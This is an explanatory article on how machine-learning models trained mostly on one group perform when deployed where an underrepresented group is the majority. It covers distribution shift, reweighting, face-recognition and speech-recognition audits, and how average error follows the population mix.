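# Models deployed where their underrepresented training group is the majority

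## What changes when the underrepresented group becomes the majority

Developers often train a machine-learning model on examples from one place and sell it in another. Suppose a company trains a model on the records of 100,000 people, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The company tests the model at home, likes the results, and sells it to a country where 10% of people belong to A and 90% to B. The model has not changed, but most of the people it now handles come from the group that supplied a tenth of its training records.

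A group can be an ethnic group, the people of a region, an age band or any other set of people whose data differ, on average, from everyone else's. Group A, the **well-represented group**, supplies most of the training data, and group B, the **underrepresented group**, supplies a small share. A **group share** is the fraction of people in a given setting who belong to a group. B's share is 10% in training and 90% in deployment, the setting where people use the model.

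"Underrepresented" describes how a group is represented in the training data. B makes up nine-tenths of the population in the new country, but it is still underrepresented because the training data have not changed. The word also doesn't imply that a group lacks power or is disadvantaged. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generative models, notes that a national minority can be a regional majority and that a small group is not necessarily marginalised.

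Medical data show how far a data set can stray from the world's population. A 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, which *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites, traced 71% of the data sets to ten countries and 41% to the United States alone. The same people can also be scarce in one body of data and plentiful in another. By the count in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, about 75% of the public collections of abdominal scans originate in the United States, Canada and Europe, and China contributes 9%. But when Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI already in clinical use, China was the largest single source of patient cohorts, at 28.7%. Not one cohort came from a low-income country. (Chen and colleagues counted the patients whom the models assessed, which is a different thing from counting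 training examples.)

### Three changes that can arrive together

In the 90/10 case so far, only the group shares change. A group B patient in the new country has the same chance of disease as one at home, and the disease shows up in her records in the same way. Researchers call this **subpopulation shift**. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) defines it as a change in P(*g*) while P(*x*, *y* | *g*) stays fixed, where *g* is a person's group, *x* is the data the model receives about the person, and *y* is the outcome. The paper's example is a hospital risk model for which a minority group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the region where hospitals will use the model.

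The overall rate of disease can still change when the rate within each group stays the same. If 5% of A patients and 15% of B patients have the disease in both countries, the overall rate is 6% at home, where 10% of patients are in group B, and 14% in the new country, where 90% are.

The outcome rate within a group can change too. For example, 15% of B patients might have the disease at home but 25% in the new country, because some risk factor is more common there. Or different kinds of patients may come to the clinic in the two countries. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model built on hospital admissions and then used by general practitioners, whose patients are mostly less ill. If the rate changes while cases and non-cases each look as before, the change is a **prior shift**, also called label shift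 or prevalence shift. In symbols, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays fixed.

The jump from 6% to 14% usually isn't a prior shift, though it is easy to mistake for one. B patients make up a quarter of all cases at home and 96% in the new country. If the disease looks even slightly different in B patients, the typical case also looks different, so P(*x* | *y*) has changed along with P(*y*).

Finally, the link between a person's true condition and the data that reach the model can change, even when group shares and outcome rates do not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates two ways this happens. In manifestation shift, the disease shows itself differently in the body. In acquisition shift, the body may be the same but the equipment differs. The paper's example is a model that researchers train on scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and clinicians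 then use with weaker 1.5-tesla machines. Records can also differ in how they are collected. Butler and colleagues mention models that learn from a body mass index measured in the clinic and then receive one that patients report themselves. For face images, the difference may come from a cheap camera at a badly lit gate.

The distinction matters in practice because a fix for one kind of change may not help with another. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators first reweight the data, counting some examples more than others to make up for differences between the hospitals, but performance hardly improves. Then they notice that the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The readings needed correcting, which reweighting could not do.

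Deployments seldom involve only one change. Butler and colleagues judge combined shifts to be more common than not in healthcare. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses a standard test of eye-disease grading with images from the United States, India and France, and the collections differ in scanner, disease prevalence and population. A model's outputs also don't show which change has occurred. If a model starts flagging twice as many patients, the cause may be more disease or a scanner with brighter images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) treats this ambiguity as its main difficulty.

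### A system that gives a probability

Some models output a probability. QRISK, for example, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and the buyer in the 90/10 case might want a similar model for its clinics.

Such a model has good **calibration** if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of having the disease, about 200 of them should turn out to have it. If 350 do, the model understates the risk for these patients. Calibration depends on both the model and the population, so the same 20% can be right in one country and wrong in another. **Recalibration** means adjusting the output probabilities to a new population without retraining the model, for instance by changing every 20% to 35%.

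Doctors usually compare a patient's risk with a **threshold**, the score at or above which a system raises an alert or, in face recognition, declares a match. For example, a clinic with a threshold of 20% might refer everyone with a risk of 20% or more for a scan.

### A system that compares two faces

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how face recognition compares two photographs. Software finds the face in each photograph, and a neural network, which has usually never processed a photograph of either person, converts each face into a list of numbers. The software then compares the two lists and outputs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares that the photographs show the same person. The vast majority of operators apply one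 fixed threshold to everyone, whatever the camera, the lighting or the person's demographic group.

A system might score comparisons from 0 to 100 and use a threshold of 80. An **impostor comparison** compares images of two different people, who may not be trying to deceive anyone. If their images score 83, the result is a false match. The **false match rate (FMR)** is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above the threshold, so 100 out of 1,000,000 gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000. A draft of NIST's guidelines for logging in to accounts also uses this figure, which Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported as a tightening from 1 in 1,000.

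If a woman's passport photograph and one she took this morning score 74, below the threshold, the system fails to recognise her. The **false non-match rate (FNMR)** is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold, so 20 failures in 1,000 such comparisons give an FNMR of 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Both rates also depend on whose photographs the tester compares, and when the photographs show two strangers, they may belong to different groups.

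Unlocking a phone by face takes one comparison, while searching a database of faces takes many. In São Paulo, the Smart Sampa system uses images from 40,000 cameras to compare faces on the street with those in judicial databases (Taipei Times, 2026). The stored set of faces is the **gallery**, and the face being searched for, here a passer-by's, is the **probe**.

Most passers-by are not in the gallery, so the system should return no match for them. The **false positive identification rate (FPIR)** is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. If 10,000 such people walk past and the system returns a match for 50 of them, the FPIR is 0.5%. The FPIR is measured per search rather than per comparison, as the FMR is, and a single search of a large gallery can involve many comparisons.

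Investigators sometimes search without a threshold. Grother and colleagues describe searches in which the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, for a person to look through. The FPIR is then 100% by construction, since every search returns somebody, and avoiding a false identification depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### Who bears each error

If a disease model underestimates a patient's risk and the probability falls below the clinic's threshold, nobody orders the scan, and a doctor finds the disease late or never. The patient often doesn't know about the error. If the model overestimates the risk, the patient has an unnecessary test and some worry, and takes a place in the queue that a sicker person needed.

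In one-to-one face checks, a false match lets an impostor into an account. Grother and colleagues class this as a security problem for the system's owner, though the customer can lose money too. They treat a false non-match as an inconvenience that a second attempt usually fixes. That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but much less so for collecting food. Since July 2025, beneficiaries of India's maternal and child nutrition programme, which serves 47.3 million people, have had to pass a face scan before collecting supplies. According to BOOM, an Indian news site, failed checks left thousands of pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children without rations. Workers' unions had warned that faces change during pregnancy, illness and ageing.

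In a search, a false match can implicate someone with no connection to the case. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes a man police arrested in 2023 over an attempt to lure a child away from a restaurant. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match. The authorities later cleared him, and he sued in June 2026. In Kentucky, police jailed a man for check fraud in 2024 after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge let his suit proceed in November 2026 and ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). These cases show the harm a single false match can do, but individual errors cannot establish whether a system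 errs more often on some groups than on others.

When a search misses a match, someone who already holds a visa under another name gets away with the fraud, and the agency that runs the system bears the loss.

Finding out whether these harms fall more heavily on one group requires a record of each person's group. In São Paulo, official data omit the race of more than half of the people convicted and jailed after Smart Sampa caught them, according to Malay Mail (2026). Amarilis Costa, who directs the lawyers' network Liberdade, argues that this gap makes it impossible to know whether the system treats Black people worse, in a country with one of the world's largest Black populations. Complete data on convicted people would not settle the question either, because police later release most of the people harmed by false matches.

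## Why a model errs more on a group it rarely saw

Even when nobody has recorded people's groups, there are good reasons to expect a model to make more errors on a group that supplied little of its training data. The group's records have little influence on the fitted model, and there are too few of them to estimate the group's patterns precisely. Collecting more data in the same proportions adds records from the group, but their share of the data, and so their influence on the model, stays small.

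### How training weighs the groups

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the average loss over the training records as low as possible. The **loss** is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If 90% of the records come from group A, those records carry 90% of the weight in that average.

Suppose a model flags a disease when a blood marker passes a cut-off. The best cut-off is 50 for A patients and 60 for B patients, and each group's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own best value. Training on the 90/10 records gives a cut-off of 51, the weighted average of 50 and 60. That is 1 unit from A's best value and 9 units from B's, so the avoidable loss is 81 times larger for a B patient than for an A patient. Training on a million records in the same proportions would still give 51. In the new country, where nine patients in ten belong to B, the best single cut-off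 is 59.

A more flexible model can avoid some of this compromise. If something else in the record gives a clue to the patient's group, the model can in effect apply a cut-off near 50 to some patients and near 60 to others. But the cut-off for B patients then depends almost entirely on B's records, of which there may not be many.

Suppose the company has only 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from B. If 15% of B patients have the disease, an estimate of that rate from 1,000 patients will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points. With 9,000 patients it would be off by about 0.4, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Unusual cases are a bigger problem. If one B patient in 200 has a rare form of the disease, the company has only about five examples of it to train on.

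### Reweighting and its limit

The company can give its existing B records more weight. To match a country that is 90% B, it gives B's 1,000 records 90% of the weight and A's 9,000 records the other 10%. Each B record then counts 81 times as much as each A record.

Asiaee and Aryan worked out what this costs. They prove an upper limit on the model's excess error in deployment, meaning the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best model of the same type for that population:

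excess error ≤ *K*(λ − π)² + *V*(λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

Here λ is the weight of B's records in training, and π is B's share of the people in deployment, 0.9 in the example. The company has n₁ records from B and n₀ from A. λ is B's share of the training records, 0.1, if the company leaves the weights unchanged, and equals π if it reweights fully.

The term with *K* is the bias, the loss from fitting the model to the wrong mix of people, as with the cut-off of 51 where 59 was best. *K* stands for βG²/2μ². *G* measures how differently the two groups' losses respond to changes in the parameters. It is the length of the difference between the gradients of their average losses, taken at the best model for the deployment population. β is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and μ is a lower limit, which comes from a penalty that the developer adds to keep the parameters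 small. A wrong weight moves the fitted parameters by at most |λ − π|G/μ from their best values, and the loss grows with the square of that distance. If both groups need the same model, *G* is zero and the wrong mix causes no bias.

The term with *V* is the variance, the loss from noise in the records. *V* is 2βL²/μ², where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The bracket sums the squared weights of all the records. Each of the n₁ records from B has weight λ/n₁, so together they contribute λ²/n₁, and A's records contribute (1 − λ)²/n₀.

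When all 10,000 records count equally, the bracket equals 1/10,000. Under full reweighting it is 0.81/1,000 + 0.01/9,000, or about 1/1,233, so the reweighted data are as noisy as 1,233 equally weighted records. All 10,000 records are still used, but the fit now depends almost entirely on the 1,000 people from B, and a quirk or mistake in one of their records counts 81 times as much as one in A's. The table gives the same calculation for weights in between.

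| Weight on B's records (λ) | Squared distance from B's deployment share | Equally weighted records with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no reweighting) | 0.64 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 6,923 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 3,600 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 (full reweighting) | 0 | 1,233 |

The best weight lies between the training share and the deployment share because lowering the weight from near 0.9 reduces the noise quickly while barely changing the bias. Moving from 0.9 to 0.7 brings back only a sixteenth of the original bias and gives 62% more usable records. Outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, both bias and noise get worse.

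Asiaee and Aryan's formula for the best weight is λ* = (1 − γ)π + γn₁/n, where n is the total number of records and γ = b/(a + b), with a = *K* and b = *V*(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). If *K* is one three-hundredth of *V*, for instance, γ is 0.25 and the best weight is 0.7. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, γ falls to about 0.03 and the best weight rises to about 0.87. So a company should reweight almost fully if it has plenty of data, and reweight less if it has little.

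In a simulation where the smaller group made up 10% of 2,000 records and 50% of the deployment population, the loss was lowest (0.542) at a weight of about 0.30. Full reweighting gave a loss of 0.556, worse than the 0.551 with no reweighting. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, about 0.04. A harsher test used US census data to predict income, with 500 training records, only 1% of them (about five) from women, and a test set that was half women. Accuracy was 81.3% with full reweighting, 82.1% with no reweighting, and 82.3% with a weight chosen by cross-validation. The fully reweighted model's accuracy also varied about four times as much from run to run.

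A well-chosen weight brought modest gains, at most 2.7 points of accuracy over no reweighting, on the same census data with 1,000 training records, 5% of them from women. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the method requires the developer to know each person's group and the deployment shares. Above all, it covers only subpopulation shift. If B patients in the new country differ from those at home, reweighting the old records won't supply the missing information.

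### Training the same network on different mixes

A buyer can't tell from the bound how much the training share matters in a real system. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* by training the same face recognition networks many times on different mixes of men and women. In the main experiment, every training set had 70,000 photographs of 3,967 people. The test set had equal numbers of men and women, none of whom appeared in training. For each test photograph, the software picked the most similar other photograph, and the researchers counted an error if that photograph showed a different person.

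These are the results for one of the six networks, a small one called MobileFaceNet:

| Women's share of the people in training | Error on women | Error on men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 8.2% |

The first women added to the training set helped the most. Raising their share from zero to 10% cut the error on women by 3.7 percentage points, and raising it from 10% to 50% cut it by only another 1.6. The gains shrank less for a larger network, ResNet-152 trained with a method called ArcFace, whose error on women fell from 25.2% with no women in the training set to 18.6% at 10% and 13.7% at 50%. Because the total number of people stayed fixed, the share and number of women rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a small weight in training from the effect of too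 few examples.

With men and women balanced in training, the error on women was still 1.5 to 1.6 times the error on men in all six networks. The two errors became roughly equal when women made up about 90% of the training set. In the table, raising the share of women from 50% to 90% left the error on women almost unchanged, at 6.0% and then 6.1%, while the error on men rose from 3.9% to 5.9%. The gap closed because the network got worse at recognising men, which would look like an improvement to someone who judged the network only by the ratio of the two errors.

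Part of the gap does not come from training. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random parameters, and these too did better on men when the test set was balanced. In earlier work that they review, Albiero and colleagues found in 2020 that balancing men and women in the training data narrows the gap without removing it. Gwilliam and colleagues found in 2021 that a training set with extra African faces gave more even results across races than a balanced one.

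The experiments also show what can go wrong when a developer gives scarce photographs more weight. Two experiments each included a training set of 70,000 photographs, 14,000 of them of women. The main experiment used 793 women with about 18 photographs each. The second, whose training sets had 7,934 people, half of them women, used 3,967 women with three or four photographs each. With ResNet-152 and a training method called CosFace, the error on women was 11.4% in the main experiment and 24.7% in the second. The usual training routine gives every person equal weight, so it repeated the few photographs of each woman over and over. Networks trained without this repetition did much better. Faces and medical records are very different data, but the result is consistent with that from the 1,233 records, where repeating an example also added weight without adding information.

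### Algorithms from East Asia and from the West

Buyers of a commercial system usually can't see or vary its training data, so the best-known evidence on commercial face recognition uses the developer's country as a stand-in for the makeup of that data.

In NIST's 2019 tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, Grother and colleagues found that many had high false match rates on East Asian faces, often ten or more times those on Eastern European faces. But a number of algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. They took the developer's location as a proxy for the people in its training data and noted that researchers had seen the same effect in 2011.

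That earlier study, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011), used thirteen algorithms from a 2006 NIST competition: five from China, Japan and Korea, and eight from France, Germany and the United States. The researchers put all the similarity scores on a common scale and added them up within each group to make one East Asian and one Western algorithm. Each combined algorithm compared photographs taken in studio light with photographs taken in places like corridors, for about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of white faces. At the low false match rates that security uses require, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces.

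People in a pair could differ in age or sex as well as identity, so the researchers ran a smaller test with 80 pairs matched on age and sex. They also measured accuracy over all possible thresholds instead of only the strict ones. This time both algorithms did better on white faces, though the advantage was far larger for the Western one. Twenty-six students who judged the same pairs also did relatively better on faces of their own race.

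Phillips and colleagues had no direct knowledge of the training data, but they knew that all the developers had entered an earlier competition whose images were 70% white and 22% East Asian. The East Asian teams had probably trained on those images and on more East Asian faces of their own, which would explain why their algorithms were decent on both groups. This is plausible, but developers in different countries may also choose different designs or tune their systems for different customers. The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues can't rule this out either, since they did not train any algorithms or try to explain the differences.

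According to Cherepanova and colleagues, Klare and colleagues found in a controlled study in 2012 that training only on one demographic group improved performance on that group and worsened it on the others. This result and the experiments on men and women make training data the most likely main reason for the reversal, though nobody has shown how much of the reversal it explains.

### Audits on Indian and other Global South faces

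If the developer's location matters, people in countries that import most of their face software should see more errors. Researchers in India tested this with a study modeled on *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru ran commercial tools that guess a person's gender on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The tools were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

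Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, ran a similar test on photographs of 32,184 candidates in Indian elections, about 11% of them women. They used tools from Microsoft and Amazon, the Chinese tool Face++, and FaceX, an Indian tool added because of the findings on developer location. Every tool misjudged women's gender more often than men's, and the worst was wrong for 14.68% of women. The tools' age estimates were wrong for 14.3% to 42.2% of candidates, even with a margin of ten years either way. FaceX could only choose from preset age ranges, which may have raised its error rate. Most of the photographs were front-facing and evenly lit, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain much of the error.

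In 2024 came a set of cricketers. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, collected the faces of 6,579 players, 931 of them women, and asked five systems for each player's gender. They grouped Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies as the Global South. All five systems were right on at least 97% of the men from both regions. The results for women were much worse:

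| System | Correct on women, Global North | Correct on women, Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Face++ | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| Deepface (open source) | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Libfaceid (open source) | 30.3% | 15.2% |

Only 369 of the women came from the Global South, so the exact percentages are a bit uncertain, but the gap appears in every system. More than half of the faces in Deepface's training data are of white people.

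Jaiswal and colleagues then trained Deepface a little further on just 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country. On a separate test set, its accuracy on women from the Global South rose from 30% to about 89%, while its accuracy on men from there fell from 100% to about 91%. The extra training probably moved a boundary between "man" and "woman" that had put most of these women on the wrong side, since 16 photographs can hardly have taught the network much about faces. If so, part of the original error was like the cut-off of 51 in the blood-marker example, and took little data to correct.

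None of these audits tested face recognition. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that people kept citing two studies of gender classification as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, though neither study had evaluated it. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into preset categories, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two photographs. A system can therefore do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, it may classify a woman as a man but still match her to her passport photograph. Jaiswal and colleagues could not have tested matching because they had only one photograph per cricketer.

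There is some crude Indian evidence on recognition itself. Jain and Parsheera cite press reports that government agencies told the Delhi High Court that face recognition had been as little as 2% accurate in identifying missing people and often matched missing boys to pictures of girls. Old photographs and changes in children's faces as they grow could explain much of the error.

Newer audits are scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across the Global South in ten years. They found three academic audits in South Asia, all in India and all of commercial rather than public systems, and one of these was about speech. The data set *IndicFairFace* (2026) is meant for checking whether models that handle both images and text treat people from different regions of India differently,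 not for testing face matching. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) did test matching in five cloud services and found lower accuracy for Asian women. To avoid hand-labelling, the researchers started from approximate labels, such as the names in web search results, and used the services' own representations of the faces to clean them up. That makes the test cheap to repeat, but "Asian" is a broad group, and Jain and Parsheera warn that even "Indian" is too varied to count as one group.

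### Lighting and cameras

A system can also fail on a group because of the photographs it receives after deployment. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* results page, last updated in March 2025, describes two ways in which poor photography raises false non-matches for some people more than others. Too little light or exposure hides detail in dark-skinned faces, and too much hides it in fair-skinned ones. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, it captures their faces at an angle.

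Grother and colleagues found that the order of groups by false non-match rate differed between two collections of photographs. In US mugshots, which police take with a standard photographic setup, black people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. In photographs from US border crossings, which officers take quickly and in worse conditions, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two collections contain different people, and the mugshot ranking may partly reflect how many years had passed between the photographs. But each algorithm had the same training data throughout, so the training data can't explain why the order changed. An agency with this problem may reduce errors more by improving its lighting than by improving the training set.

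According to NIST, false matches occur even in pristine images when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, and one possible reason is that the first group was underrepresented in training. Poor image quality can interact with this cause. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), which tested several systems mainly on synthetic faces, found negligible differences between groups on passport photographs. On stills and video from security cameras, however, the systems falsely matched Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, and other South and Southeast Asian faces two to three times as often as average.

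This is hard to reconcile with NIST's 2019 results, which showed large differences even in good application photographs. The newer algorithms may be better, or the synthetic passport photographs may be easier to tell apart than real ones. But if the pattern holds for real faces, a police force that buys a system because of its results with passport photographs could find a large gap in error rates between groups once it connects its street cameras.

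## How average error follows the population mix

Once a tester knows a model's error on each group, whatever the cause, the average error in any population takes only arithmetic. Multiply each group's error by its share of the population and add up the results:

average error = sum over all groups of (group share × group error)

Suppose the model in the 90/10 case makes errors on 2% of A patients and 10% of B patients. At home, 1,000 patients include 900 from A, with 18 errors, and 100 from B, with 10, so the average error is 2.8%. In the new country, 1,000 patients include 100 from A, with 2 errors, and 900 from B, with 90, so the average error is 9.2%. The model's error rate for each group is unchanged, but its average error has more than tripled.

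With two groups, the change in the average is the change in B's share times the gap between the two errors. Here that is 0.8 × 8 percentage points, or 6.4 points. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a version for any number of groups:

change in average error = *d* × (*R*max − *R*min) × *A*

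The first factor, *d*, is the fraction of the population that has moved from one group to another. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. *R*max and *R*min are the errors on the worst-served and best-served groups. Shares always add up to one, so any share that some groups gain, others must lose. The change in the average is therefore *d* times the difference between the average error of the groups that gained and the average error of the groups that lost. *A* is that difference divided by *R*max − *R*min, so it lies between −1 and 1 and gives the direction of the shift.

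Suppose a model has errors of 2%, 4% and 10% on three groups that make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the home population. If 60% of the population moves from the first group to the third, *A* is 1 and the average error rises by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 percentage points. If that 60% moves to the second group instead, *A* is 0.25 and the average error rises by 1.2 points. If the population shifts towards the best-served group, *A* is negative and the average error falls.

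Because *A* can't exceed 1, the average error can rise by at most the product of the first two factors. For example, a buyer who knows that no more than 30% of the population will differ in group, and that the model's highest and lowest group errors are 8 points apart, can calculate that the average will rise by at most 2.4 points.

The average weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the population that the rate is measured on. A disease model's miss rate, for example, is measured only on people who have the disease, so the relevant share is B's share of cases. In the earlier example, where the disease is three times as common in B, that share rises from 25% at home to 96% in the new country. If the model misses 10% of A's cases and 30% of B's, it misses 15% of all cases at home and about 29% in the new country.

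### Which model is better depends on the mix

Suppose the buyer also considers a second model, with errors of 4% on A and 5% on B.

| B's share of the population | First model (2% on A, 10% on B) | Second model (4% on A, 5% on B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% (home) | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 29% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| 90% (new country) | 9.2% | 4.9% |

The first model is clearly better in the home country, so a developer who picks by average error will sell it. In the new country, it makes nearly twice as many errors as the model the developer rejected. The first model's error rate is 2 points lower for A patients and 5 points higher for B patients, so the two models have the same average error when B's share is 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29%. A ranking by average error can therefore reverse in a population with a different mix. If one model does better on every group,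 it has the lower average error in any mix.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove that requiring a model's error to be equal across groups can raise or lower its average error in the new population, depending on the group shares there. If this requirement changed the first model's error to 5% for every group, its average error would rise in the training population but fall wherever B's share exceeded 37.5%.

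Some measures of accuracy are harder to predict than average error. A common one in medicine is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. In a mixed population, the two may come from different groups, so the AUROC also depends on how the model's scores for one group compare with its scores for the other. Testing each group separately doesn't measure this.

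*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. A model can rank every case above every non-case within each group, for a perfect AUROC of 1, but also score everyone in B above everyone in A. If the population is split equally and the disease is equally common in both groups, a quarter of the comparisons are between a case from A and a non-case from B, and the model gets all of these wrong. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.75. A rival with an AUROC of 0.8 in every population has a higher overall AUROC, despite being worse on both groups.

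The effect also appears in real data, though with tasks rather than groups of people. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using 11,019 saved answers to four sets of questions. For 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four sets but the lower AUROC in some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution on every set. They also compared confidence scores for an image classifier on distorted photographs. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score did better on all four families of distortion, and in all 15 it also did better in every mixture of them. Reversals are therefore possible but not usual, and some of the mixtures that produce them may never occur in practice.

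### Speech recognition in a country with a different accent

Speech recognition is a good real-world test of the formula because researchers now report errors by accent and language. The usual measure is the **word error rate**, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For this measure, a group's share in the formula is its share of the words spoken.

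*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve openly available models on customer service calls acted out by 156 people in fourteen English accents. Professional annotators transcribed all the calls under the same rules, which makes the accents easier to compare than in most tests. The first two columns of figures below are the measured word error rates. The last two apply the formula to countries where 10% and 90% of the words are in Indian English.

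| Model | General American | Indian | 90% American, 10% Indian | 10% American, 90% Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.0% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| Parakeet v3 | 5.5% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.2% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite 2B | 7.9% | 18.8% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 9.9% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |

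Every model has a higher error in the second country than at home, and the error of Qwen3-ASR, the best model at home, nearly doubles. The ranking of the top four models also reverses. Qwen3-ASR and Phi-4 have equal error when Indian English makes up about 57% of the words. But these four models are within a point of each other in the second country, and the test has only 13 Indian speakers and no confidence intervals, so they are best treated as tied.

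The last two models differ by much more. Granite 2B is about one point better than Whisper Large v3 in the first country and six points worse in the second. Its average error over all fourteen accents is also lower, at 13.3% against 15.0%, so a buyer who looked only at the average would choose Granite. That average gives every accent the same weight, but Scottish, Singaporean and Indian English are not equally common in any country.

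Even the larger reversal depends on how the operator splits the audio. The figures in the table come from recordings that software split at pauses in the speech. When Beck and colleagues instead cut the calls every 30 seconds, Whisper Large v3's average error over all accents rose from 15.0% to 42.9%, while Granite 2B's rose only from 13.3% to 14.0%. An Indian call centre that cut its audio this way would probably be better off with Granite after all.

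*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a larger Indian test. It evaluated 14 systems on telephone conversations in 15 languages, with 36,691 speakers. Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam, had the lowest error on 13 of the 15 languages. On Hindi, its word error rate was 5.0%, against 6.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On Bhojpuri, which speech models handle much less well, the rates were 20.9% for Sarvam Audio and 18.4% for Gemini. The two systems have equal error rates when Bhojpuri makes up 2/7 of the words, by coincidence the same share as in the invented example. In a district where 90% of the speech is Bhojpuri, the formula gives 19.3% for Sarvam Audio and 17.2% for Gemini. The study used another Google model to list the acceptable spellings of each word, which may have favoured Gemini slightly.

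### When a group does not behave as it did in testing

All these calculations assume that each group's error in the new country will equal its error in the test. This is a weaker assumption than subpopulation shift because, as Maity and colleagues point out, only the average loss on each group has to stay the same. B patients abroad can differ from those at home in many ways as long as the model does equally well on them on average.

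The assumption can fail because "group B" is several groups. The B people in a home test may be emigrants from one region, or students who answered an advertisement. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, mapped the errors of IndicConformer, an open Indian speech model, by district. In the state of Karnataka, its word error rate was 18.2% in the southern district of Hassan and 54.9% in the northern district of Koppal. A company that tested only speakers from Hassan and applied the formula to the whole state would expect far too few errors. Splitting the group and applying the formula to the parts would fix this, but it requires knowing each part's error rate and share of the population.

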